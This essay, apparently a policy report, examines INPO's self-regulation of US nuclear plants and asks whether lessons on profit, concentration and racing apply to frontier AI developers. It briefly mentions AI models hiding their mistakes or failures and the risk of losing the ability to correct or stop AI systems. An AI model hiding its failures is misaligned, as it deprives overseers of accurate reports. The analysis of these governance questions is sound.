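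INPO now spends less time at plants that do well. Since 2021 it has alternated full reviews by 18 to 25 people with smaller visits two years later. It sends at least four people on these smaller visits, and more to plants it is concerned about. Between visits, its staff watch each plant's operating data for early signs of decline.

INPO also collects reports of faults and near misses from every plant and circulates the lessons without naming the site. Members must act on its recommendations after the most important events, and INPO teams check that they have. These practices address the failure of 1977, when one plant's experience did not reach another.

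### Ratings, peer pressure and insurance

INPO gives each site a rating from 1, the best, to 5. In 2011 about 40% of sites had a 1, another 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

Each year, usually in November, INPO's president meets the chief executives in a private room and tells them the rating of every site. Claims Journal reported in 2010 that attendance was mandatory. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain the rating at the meeting. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, the top rating, which a former industry executive compared to winning an Academy Award. Without this pressure, a chief executive who runs dozens of power stations might pay little attention to one reactor. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors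 but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

The ratings also affect what owners pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company owned by the operators, covers plant damage, cleanup costs and losses from long outages. It charges sites less if INPO rates them better. As Shavell's analysis would suggest, insurance encourages care much better when the insurer can see how careful each customer is. The insurer also requires owners to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight, and no owner has ever tried the second option.

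If a member ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive first speaks to the member's chief executive, then goes to the member's board of directors, and can finally suspend its membership. INPO can't fine a company or shut down a reactor.

### Training and secrecy

INPO also oversees accreditation of the industry's training programmes. Its staff inspect each programme, and a separate board decides whether to accredit it, put it on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Programmes must renew their accreditation every six years. The NRC accepts accreditation as a way to meet its own training rule, so it relies on INPO for part of its oversight of training.

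Almost everything else is confidential. Members may not pass INPO's reports to outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage, and they try to keep the reports out of lawsuits. INPO argues that staff would not speak frankly to inspectors if their words might appear in a newspaper. If INPO finds a violation that the plant must report by law, it tells the plant's managers first and, if they don't report it, makes sure the NRC finds out.

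Keeping the ratings secret protects honest operators from embarrassment, but it also protects bad ones. Residents near a plant can't find out that it has a poor rating, such as a 4, and independent researchers can't easily test whether the ratings predict accidents or whether plants improve because of them.

### Peach Bottom

The most famous use of INPO's power was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. On 11 January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a twelve-page letter to a committee of the company's board.

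In December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported that the plant's performance was declining. A year later they found its standards "unacceptably low" and gave it a rating of 5. Pate thought the company's managers were defensive and wrote to the chief executive again. In October 1986 INPO saw some improvement and changed the rating from 5 to the better grade of 4.

The NRC was worried too. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 after a series of mistakes by operators, and its chairman later met the chief executive privately. The company responded partly by hiring six engineers from General Electric, one or more for each shift, to make the operators behave more professionally. The engineers saw operators sleeping on duty and told the company's managers. When the managers failed to correct the problem, the engineers told the NRC, which shut the plant down on 31 March 1987.

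In his letter, Pate attributed the NRC's shutdown order to reports of sleeping operators, and the NRC's chairman gave the same reason at a later meeting. The oil spill commission gives INPO more credit than the letter supports, writing that INPO's concerns led to the order. INPO had identified the plant's bad management more than two years before the shutdown but had failed to change it, and it had raised the plant's rating five months before the shutdown.

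INPO had more influence once the plant was losing money. In April 1987 the chief executive asked INPO to form a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery. The company then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. INPO told a board committee that the plan might satisfy the NRC but was unlikely to bring lasting change, because headquarters had not changed its basic approach to managing reactors. In September INPO gave the plant another rating of 5. When inspectors presented their findings, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about problems when the company had just reorganised.

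In December an INPO manager read the company's interviews with staff, after some resistance from its chief operating officer. One or more witnesses described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others described video games and rubber-band fights. In his letter, Pate called the operators' conduct an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, but blamed senior managers for it. He noted that the operators had lost their jobs or faced other penalties, while nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC.

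Several top executives then lost their jobs. The NRC required substantial changes throughout the company before it would allow a restart, and the reactors returned to service in 1989. INPO made it hard for the board to treat the scandal as a problem with a few operators, but the board was listening at a time when the NRC had shut down both reactors. INPO's warnings in 1985 and 1986, before the shutdown, were just as clear, and executives were able to resist them.

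### The industry's record since 1980

US reactors have become much more reliable since INPO's founding. They ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by 2010. A typical reactor had about seven automatic scrams in 1980, while Davis and Wolfram found an average of 0.73 a year for 1999–2009. The oil spill commission reported that the industry's collective radiation figures, which mostly reflect workers' doses, had fallen by a factor of six since the 1980s.

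After two years of record lows, scrams increased in late 2023 and early 2024, and INPO traced many of them to equipment such as turbines and transformers. INPO wants to halve serious equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level by 2030, but admits that this is proving difficult.

These trends can't show how much INPO contributed, because every US operator belongs to it. Researchers could compare sold reactors with unsold ones, but they have no American reactors outside INPO to compare with its members' reactors. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required new equipment, better emergency procedures and more simulator training. Operators gained experience too, and companies later sold many reactors to merchant owners.

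Most of the fall in scrams came in the 1980s, before the first sale of a reactor, so new owners can't have caused it. But output improved slowly during INPO's first decade, from about 56% of reactors' maximum in 1980 to 66% in 1990, before reaching 88% in 2000. The slow start was partly because operators had to stop reactors to install equipment newly required by the NRC. Output therefore probably understates what INPO and the NRC achieved in the 1980s. It may overstate INPO's contribution in the 1990s, because utilities were also preparing for competition.

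A 1998 modelling study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to isolate INPO's effect. According to Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, the study found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power, even when the aim was safety rather than efficiency. This is plausible, since many of the same faults threaten both. But the result depends on the modellers' assumptions about plants, so it can't replace the missing comparison group.

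INPO executive Jeff Place says the utilities' own teams deserve most of the credit, and he lists several other industry bodies that helped (*Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, Nuclear News, 2026).

INPO's visits to plants with problems are also hard to evaluate, because bad results often improve without help. Suppose that 100 equally safe reactors average one scram a year each, and that INPO helps those that have three or more. If scrams follow a Poisson distribution, the share of reactors that get help is

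$$1 - e^{-1}\left(1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \approx 8\%.$$

Those eight reactors will have had about 3.3 scrams each. The next year they will average one again, a 70% fall, even if the help had no effect.

The same problem affects one of INPO's better examples. Faults in main generators, the machines that produce a plant's electricity, caused about two scrams a year across the industry until the late 1990s and about five by 2003. INPO began sending teams to look at generators in 2004 and stopped when performance improved. By 2016 problems had increased again, and INPO resumed the checks. You would expect this pattern if the visits worked. But the numbers are so small that chance could explain some of the pattern, and ageing generators may explain some of the rest.

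INPO also clearly failed at Millstone and Davis-Besse, whose owners were members throughout the years they neglected the plants. Neither INPO nor the NRC stopped Davis-Besse's managers from leaving boric acid on the reactor lid. In 2003, after leaks of the acid had corroded reactor parts at several plants, INPO began dedicated visits to look for such leaks.

On this evidence, INPO probably helped, mostly with the ordinary faults that also cost owners money. Place says that recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10m. If that is right, INPO pays for itself by preventing one scram per reactor every eight or nine years. It is harder to say whether INPO has made a meltdown less likely, because scrams are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster.

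### What INPO's power rests on

Four conditions seem to have helped INPO: an accident at one plant could ruin all the owners, the owners did not compete for customers, they were few and ran similar plants, and a strong regulator backed INPO. Other industries have met only some of these conditions. The judgements in the table are rough.

| Industry body | Shared harm from one accident | Competition for customers | Few, similar members | Strong regulator |
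|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | High | Little at first, more since the late 1990s | Yes | Yes |
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | High for explosions, lower for pollution | Strong | No | Varies by hazard |
| Japan's nuclear peer-review body before 2011 | High | Little | Yes | No |
| US offshore oil's safety centre | Moderate | Strong | No | Stronger after 2010 |
| US airlines' joint safety team | Moderate | Strong | Partly | Yes |

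#### Shared ruin

The engineer Jack Devanney argues that liability law gave reactor owners their common interest, because the Price-Anderson Act charges every owner after a large accident, so in effect they insure one another. Liability can't have been the main reason for founding INPO in 1979, when the charge was only $5m per reactor. Owners had more to fear from new rules and from a public that might want their plants closed. The charge is now about $166m per reactor, which makes Devanney's argument stronger today.

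Firms may police one another less strictly when they share only some of the harm from an accident, as in the chemical industry. Chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme in Canada in 1985, after a toxic gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main US trade association soon adopted it and required its members to take part. In its early years the programme had no independent inspections, and the association did not expel any members for breaking the rules.

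Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other US chemical companies, using the toxic releases that factories must report to the government. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires. The oil spill commission cites a more favourable analysis, which found that executives of leading firms pressed others to comply. If they did, the pressure was not enough to make members reduce pollution as fast as non-members.

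Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that it reduced accidents at members' plants by about 70%, although in a companion study they found that it increased toxic pollution. Both results depend on how well they corrected for differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. But the combination makes sense, because members had more reason to press one another about explosions than about pollution. An explosion at one plant makes people afraid of all chemical plants, while few people notice a slow leak of pollution.

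#### Competition for customers

The utilities that founded INPO were still local monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping one another. Many reactors have since competed in wholesale markets, yet their owners still share what they learn about safety. They withhold some other information, such as data on power markets. Electricity is the same whoever generates it, so an owner can't win customers by keeping a safer refueling method secret.

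Airlines compete much harder than reactor operators do and still cooperate on safety. In the late 1990s the FAA and the industry set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which includes airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies. Its members study accidents and hazards together, choose the changes that would prevent the most deaths, and agree to adopt them. Airlines also pool flight data and pilots' reports, with names removed, to find dangers before they cause a crash.

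The team aimed to cut the risk of death in US commercial aviation by 80% in ten years, and reported a fall of 83%. Some of the fall may be luck, since the earlier period included an unusually deadly stretch in the mid-1990s. Airlines were also buying better planes, and the FAA required some of the improvements, including equipment that warns pilots of high ground. Still, the example suggests that firms can cooperate on safety without being monopolies. It may be enough that they don't compete on safety. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for AI from both aviation and nuclear power.

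The airlines' team does less than INPO. It identifies common hazards but doesn't rate airlines or make their chief executives explain bad results to rivals, and it leaves the FAA to deal with an airline that neglects safety. Competition may be a greater obstacle to companies disciplining one another, because a company could use an inspection to learn a rival's secrets or use a bad rating to take its customers.

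#### Few and similar members

The US nuclear industry has only a few dozen sites, so a chief executive can easily remember their ratings and knows most of the people responsible for them. American reactors are also similar enough for an engineer from one plant to judge another. Both facts probably make it easier for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to expose bad management. Consolidation could eventually weaken INPO's influence, because the largest US operator, which now runs more than 20 reactors and pays dues on all of them, might be harder to discipline than a utility with two.

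Offshore oil companies are much more varied. They range from global companies to small independents, drill in very different conditions, and hire contractors for much of the dangerous work. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill, the commission recommended an industry safety institute modelled partly on INPO. It expected some companies to worry about revealing valuable technology to rivals, or about breaking antitrust law by working together.

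The commission insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), a lobbying group that had long opposed stricter rules. The industry nevertheless founded the Center for Offshore Safety as part of the API in 2011. The centre sets standards for safety audits and shares lessons from incidents, but it doesn't grade each company in front of the others. No US blowout since then has approached the scale of the 2010 blowout, but this can't be credited to the centre alone, because the government also tightened its drilling rules and replaced the agency that enforced them.

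#### A regulator that can act

Rees compares the NRC to a gorilla in INPO's closet. Managers listen to INPO partly because they know the NRC can punish them much more harshly. The case of Peach Bottom supports this view, since the plant's operator resisted INPO until the NRC had shut down its reactors.

Japan had the other three conditions before 2011. It had only ten reactor operators, all similar, most were regional monopolies, and a disaster at one could shut down the reactors of all ten. In 2005 the industry founded the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute, partly on INPO's model. The institute sent teams to review plants, but it had little authority over the companies that paid for it. Its reviews did not lead Tokyo Electric to protect Fukushima Daiichi against the tsunami that the company's own engineers had calculated.

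The Japanese regulator was too close to the companies to make up for a weak industry institute. In 2012 the industry replaced that institute with a stronger one, the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute. The case suggests that the risk of one firm's accident ruining the others is not enough to make firms discipline one another. Tokyo Electric's competitors had a strong interest in a higher sea wall at Fukushima Daiichi but no effective way to demand one.

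Japan's industry body also lacked INPO's long experience and influence over chief executives, so a stronger regulator might not have been enough. But no case here shows an industry body controlling, without help from the state, a company determined to resist it.

### New reactor companies and fewer inspections

In 2026, two of these conditions are weaker in the United States than they have been for decades. New companies are building small reactors of unfamiliar designs, and the government wants to regulate them less.

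By April, only one of the nine companies in the Department of Energy's programme to test new reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, according to Camacho. Oklo hoped to join that year, and three others said they might join one of INPO's programmes. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Place acknowledged that INPO had developed around large conventional plants. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was talking to another five.

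The start-ups have reasonable grounds to hesitate about joining INPO. A test reactor that produces almost no power can't cause an accident like Three Mile Island, and an inspection designed for a plant with hundreds of staff may suit it badly. But a start-up also has less to lose than the owner of twenty working reactors. If a start-up caused an accident, limited liability would cap its loss, while the established companies might face new rules and a hostile public. Those companies therefore have more reason to want the start-ups in INPO than the start-ups have to join.

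Four of the new reactors sustained a nuclear reaction for the first time between 4 June and 4 July 2026, and a fifth followed shortly afterwards, according to TRTR, an organisation for research and test reactors. None of the five companies, Antares, Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy, Aalo and Oklo, was in INPO's supplier programme in April. They also used a Department of Energy approval process that avoids the usual NRC review. These tests therefore took place without oversight from INPO or the NRC, the two organisations that had overseen commercial reactors since 1979. The companies will face NRC review if they want to sell power commercially under its licences.

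The NRC meanwhile planned to inspect existing plants less often. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, justified this partly by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture, and said INPO's reviews were far more intrusive than the NRC's. That may be true, and inspectors could do more good by spending less time at the best plants. But INPO has also moved to smaller visits at plants that do well, so those plants could get less attention from both. If fewer inspections also made an NRC shutdown less likely, managers would have less reason to listen to INPO.

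In September the NRC's chairman also defended removing the principle that plants should keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. POWER Magazine's *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* (2026) gives the chairman's argument that clear dose thresholds would replace a vague expectation without lowering safety. A fixed threshold is easier to enforce, but it gives a plant that already meets it no legal reason to reduce doses further. Any pressure to do better would then have to come from the owners or from bodies such as INPO.

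One company from outside the established industry did become a full member of INPO. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that on 21 July 2026 INPO accepted TerraPower, which is building a 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming, as its first operating member with an advanced design. TerraPower was already in the supplier programme and is not one of the nine companies in the government's pilot. It began building in April with the NRC's permission and plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028. Other companies may join when they need insurance for commercial plants, because insurers consider whether a plant meets INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover it and what to charge.

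## Whether the findings on profit and concentration apply to AI developers

Reactor owners had a financial reason to be careful, because a broken reactor stopped earning money and the NRC could close a plant it considered unsafe. The financially weakest airlines seem to have had more accidents partly because they lacked cash for maintenance. Whether either finding applies to a company that trains AI models depends on who pays for the harm, whether failures interrupt sales, what a regulator can stop, and how the company makes its money.

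### Who pays for the harm

The biggest developers have far more to lose than any airline or reactor owner. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑*, a Korean news report (정, 2026), said the market expected a valuation of about $1.5tn. By Shavell's reasoning about firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause, this counts in favour of large developers.

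But a company's wealth gives it a reason to be careful only if someone can make it pay for the harm it causes. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital bears most of the damage, and courts have not settled how much the developer owes. Courts are hearing more claims about harm to individual users. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade developers for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over alleged harm to minors.

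The usual reasoning about liability does not hold in the worst cases. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders would share in such a loss, but they would lose just as much if a rival's system caused it. A reactor owner who builds a higher flood wall protects the plant whatever other owners do, whereas a developer gains much less from holding back if it expects a rival to build the dangerous system anyway.

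### Failures that do not stop sales

A scram, or emergency shutdown, takes a reactor off the grid at once, but an AI model that hides its mistakes or helps someone design a weapon can stay on sale until somebody notices and acts. Developers have a commercial reason to fix faults that annoy customers, such as a programming assistant deleting files. As with reactors, ordinary faults that cost the owner money get more attention than the risk of a rare disaster.

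A government order can interrupt an AI developer's revenue. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, made Anthropic suspend its new Fable 5 model within days of release. OpenAI then limited early access to GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, before a public launch on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

Anthropic's revenue averaged about $185m a day in the third quarter, so a long ban on all its models would cost far more than the $1.27m a day that a closed reactor loses. The actual suspension affected only the newest models and lasted a few weeks, and Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 144% that quarter. The Commerce Department acted under export-control rules because it feared what attackers could do with the model. No US agency has general authority to inspect AI developers and close them for careless work, as the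 NRC has over nuclear plants.

### Accidents that nobody can count

Rose could divide an airline's accidents by its flights. There is no agreed definition of an AI accident, and no obvious equivalent of a flight. The equivalent could be a question put to a chatbot, an hour of unsupervised work or a whole training run.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan (2026) notes that experts have no accepted way to measure loss of control, the danger that people become unable to correct or stop an AI system. Khan compares the proposals' term "critical safety incident" with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. According to Hashim and Irwin, the federal government only began setting up a way to report AI incidents in October 2026.

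Better reporting would solve only part of the problem, because the technology changes so fast. American reactors have run for decades with much the same design, while developers replace their best models every few months. If a model causes ten serious incidents in its first six months and its successor causes four, the developer may have become more careful, but perhaps customers used the new model for safer tasks, or the new model was better at hiding its failures. A researcher would have to separate these explanations before asking whether the developer's profits contributed to the drop.

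### Which developers make money

Anthropic is close to breaking even. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating profit of $974m on revenue of $11.6bn in the second quarter of 2026, a margin of about 8%, and an operating loss of $567m on revenue of $17bn in the third, a margin of about −3%. Anthropic's preferred margin, which excludes pay in shares and a charge for matching employees' donations, was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. The company blamed the fall mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs more than computing power bought on long-term contracts.

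OpenAI depends on investors. Its revenue reached $10bn in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, puts its operating loss at $10.9bn, a margin of −109%. The loss excludes another $2.6bn of share-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Including the share-based pay would lower the margin to about −135%.

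Other developers belong to companies that make their money from other businesses. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had an operating margin of roughly 30% in 2025. Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising, had a margin of roughly 40%. Neither company publishes separate accounts for the teams that train its frontier models. Alibaba's cloud division is also profitable. xAI was losing money when the rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026, as was the Chinese developer Z.ai when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and the French start-up Mistral do not publish quarterly results.

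### Why last year's margin means little

An airline with a margin of −5% may have to cut spending within months. OpenAI's margin is below −100%, yet it keeps expanding because investors expect much larger profits later. Much of its loss comes from building future models, which accountants record as a current expense, so the loss reflects how much OpenAI chooses to invest as well as how well its existing products sell.

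Growth makes past margins even less useful. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4bn to $17bn in a year, so last year's accounts describe a company less than a tenth as large. The definition matters too, since Anthropic had either a profit or a loss in the third quarter, depending on which costs one counts. If Rose's airline estimate applied to the adjusted margins of the two companies, OpenAI would have

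$$e^{0.969 \times 1.24} \approx 3.3$$

times as many accidents as Anthropic. That calculation is meaningless. The gap between their margins is 124 percentage points, whereas one standard deviation in Rose's data was 7.6 points.

A better measure of financial pressure is cash runway, the time until a company runs out of money at its current rate. A developer with $60bn that spends $3.6bn a month more than it receives has a runway of about 17 months. A developer with three years of runway could postpone a release without endangering itself, while one with six months left might need an impressive new model before its next round of fundraising.

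Runway is calculated as if spending will stay the same, so one also needs to know how much of the planned spending depends on money not yet raised. Suppose a developer has $40bn, expects $70bn of revenue next year and plans to spend $130bn. It must raise $20bn, or $40bn if revenue turns out to be $50bn. A $20bn revenue shortfall is plausible. Landymore reports that OpenAI announced annualised revenue of about $50bn in October, $20bn less than it had told investors a month earlier.

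By these measures Anthropic is secure in the short run. It had $146.6bn of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and $69.8bn of its commitments, mostly for computing power, falls due within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's prospectus that it had raised $141bn and still had $131bn of it. But Anthropic has committed to spend $447.5bn by the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at $17bn a quarter for the 17 quarters until then, it would receive $289bn. Adding all its cash and credit would bring the total to about $436bn, which is less than its commitments even before it pays its staff. Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing, raises more money or renegotiates.

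Shares in AI companies and their suppliers fell sharply in October and November 2026, but Anthropic still sold shares to the public. Its shares fell below their $83 offer price in late November but were trading at almost $99 on 30 November, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which cites Reuters. OpenAI was still preparing to list, so it is too early to say how much the fall will cost it. A company whose share price drops by a third has to sell 50% more shares to raise the same amount. Alphabet and Meta can pay for training out of their own profits, so a long slump would put much more pressure on OpenAI than on them.

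If financial pressure makes developers careless, the effect should be strongest at those with little cash left, just as Rose's estimates were largest for small airlines. To test this, researchers could check whether developers spend less time testing models they release shortly before raising money.

### Races to be first

A reactor earns its profit by running steadily for decades. AI developers also earn money from daily use, but they can't count on keeping that income unless their models keep improving. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600m between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to help build better AI.

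*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, takes this to the extreme by assuming that only the first team to build a very powerful AI matters. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of precaution $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI is safe with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise.

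A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at $1 - e$, where $e$ is called enmity. If $e$ is 0, a team does not care who wins. If $e$ is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, and all of them take the same precautions. If one team reduces its precautions by a small amount $\delta$, its chance of winning rises by $\delta/\mu$. Each extra win replaces a rival's victory with its own, which is worth $es$. But the team would have won anyway in $1/n$ of cases, and in those its AI is now less safe by $\delta$. The gain and the loss are equal when

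$$\frac{es}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{ne}.$$

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when $\mu = 1$.

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 80% |

In this version of the model, the risk of disaster depends only on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Fewer teams are therefore safer if their enmity stays the same, which supports the argument for concentration. But five teams with an enmity of 0.25 have a 20% chance of disaster, while two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 50% chance. A merger could therefore increase the danger if it left two companies competing as fiercely as Boeing and Airbus did when Boeing rushed the 737 MAX.

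Reducing the number of teams can also make the outcome less safe if each team knows its own capability. A team's precautions are then $s = c/(1 + e(n-1))$, where $c$ is its capability, $e$ is enmity and $n$ is the number of teams, so less capable teams take fewer precautions. When enmity is below about 0.14, three teams are slightly safer than two, because a third team makes it more likely that the winner is very capable and therefore more careful. If the teams know one another's capabilities as well, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by $e$, up to the maximum of 1. Concentration then helps only if it gives the leader a bigger lead.

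The model does not include a team's present wealth. Profit matters only as a prize for finishing first, and a larger prize increases $e$, which makes the race more dangerous.

The Anh Han and colleagues (2020) modelled races between pairs of developers who choose whether to take precautions and, over time, imitate successful strategies. Careless developers work $v$ times as fast, but each has a probability $p$ of a disaster that destroys its winnings. When the prize is large, everyone would do better by being careful if $p$ is above $1 - 1/v$, but carelessness tends to spread unless $p$ is above $1 - 1/(3v)$. If careless developers are 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. At any risk between them, carelessness tends to spread and leave everyone worse off, even though each race has only two developers. A bigger prize would not change the thresholds.

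Another model bears on taxing large training runs. Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager (2023) modelled developers who divide their money between performance and safety, and asked what happens when computing power becomes more expensive. For identical developers, the higher price improved safety only if performance responded more strongly to spending than safety did. A large enough subsidy to one developer could make a disaster very unlikely, but subsidising a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than the others often made things worse. Policymakers would need to know a lot about the companies before deciding that making one richer would help.

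Older work on innovation explains why a dominant firm might slow down. Kenneth Arrow (1962) pointed out that a monopolist's new product partly replaces its old one, so the monopolist gains less from inventing it than a newcomer would. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982) showed that the result can reverse when a newcomer threatens to invent the product first, because the monopolist then stands to lose its monopoly. A dominant AI developer might therefore feel free to wait if it expected no rival, but might hurry if it expected a Chinese competitor within a year.

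These models leave out inspectors and customers, and assume that safety work only slows a developer down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes that assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best when the careful company is in the lead.

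Amodei also accepts that competition can push the other way, and many people who work in the industry think it does. In the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to help develop ways to slow the whole industry. Employees are better placed than outsiders to see this pressure, but their statement does not show how much it affects particular decisions.

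### What outsiders lose when there are fewer developers

Rivals show outsiders what a careful company could do, but the race models count them only as a source of haste. If four developers let independent experts test a model before release and the fifth refuses, everyone can see that the fifth could have done it. Andrei Shleifer (1985) showed how a regulator can use this kind of comparison to control local monopolies, by judging each firm's costs against those of similar firms. If there were only one AI developer, a regulator would have no such comparison and would have to take the developer's word on what was possible.

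Employees and customers also need other companies to turn to. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes leaving and complaining as the two ways people can respond to a declining organisation. In 2021, several researchers who thought OpenAI was not careful enough left and founded Anthropic. Amodei's story about job candidates also depends on having several employers, because companies that lose a recruit to a competitor learn what it takes to attract the next one.

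Governments would also depend heavily on a sole developer. According to Khan, the US government lacks the model access, methods and staff to evaluate frontier systems by itself. Khan also warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. Ordering a sole developer to stop would be hard if hospitals, banks and the armed forces all used its models. Similarly, the British government could not simply let British Energy close when the company ran out of money.

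The strongest reply is that each additional developer is another company that might cause a catastrophe. Suppose each has an independent 2% chance of causing one in a year. The total risk is then about 4% with two developers and about 10% with five. To make five as safe as two, comparison and outside scrutiny would have to cut each developer's risk by 60%, to 0.8%, which is a lot to expect. However, this calculation assumes that a developer's risk does not depend on its size. If the main danger is criminals misusing models, two companies serving all the world's users might present about as much risk as five.

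Comparing capabilities can encourage haste, because developers that find they are behind may take more risks, as they do in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Comparing safety practices puts pressure on the developers with the worst practices to improve, but capabilities are currently much easier to compare.

### Safety grades and profitability

The newest edition of the safety index, from July 2026, allows a crude test of whether profitable developers are more careful. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including how they assess risks and how they plan to control very capable systems. The scores use the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

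| Developer | Grade | Score | Finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Close to breaking even |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Large losses |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Part of a very profitable company |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Very profitable |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Losses |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | Profitable |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Losses before SpaceX bought it |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No published results |
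| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No published quarterly results |

The scores show no clear pattern by profitability. OpenAI scores higher than Google DeepMind and Meta despite its large losses. The profitable developers average 1.72 and the loss-making ones 1.27 if Anthropic is counted as profitable, but 1.40 and 1.62 if it is counted as loss-making. Anthropic moved from profit to loss between the second and third quarters, so which group scores higher depends on which quarter's accounts one uses.

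Seven developers with known finances are far too few to establish whether profit correlates with safety scores. By the conventions used earlier for airline accidents, a sample of seven gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is about 0.89 or higher. Detecting a modest correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 developers, and Khan counts roughly five frontier labs.

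The scores also don't measure accidents. Reviewers relied mostly on what companies disclosed, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor safety. The five companies that answered its survey averaged 1.83, and the four that did not averaged 0.58. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in care, but a company that hides good practices would also get a low score. The developers differ in many other ways, including country, size and founders' beliefs.

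Following each company over several years, as Rose did with airlines, would remove some of these differences. Since the winter 2025 edition, Meta has risen from a D to a D+ and OpenAI has fallen from a C+ to a C, while Anthropic's grade has stayed the same despite its much stronger finances. These results are hard to interpret so far, because a one-step change could also come from a new reviewer or a new question.

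The index contains stronger evidence that money doesn't ensure caution. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some made their promises depend on what competitors do. Alphabet and Meta could easily have afforded a pause, so their retreat is much more consistent with a fear of falling behind than with a shortage of cash.

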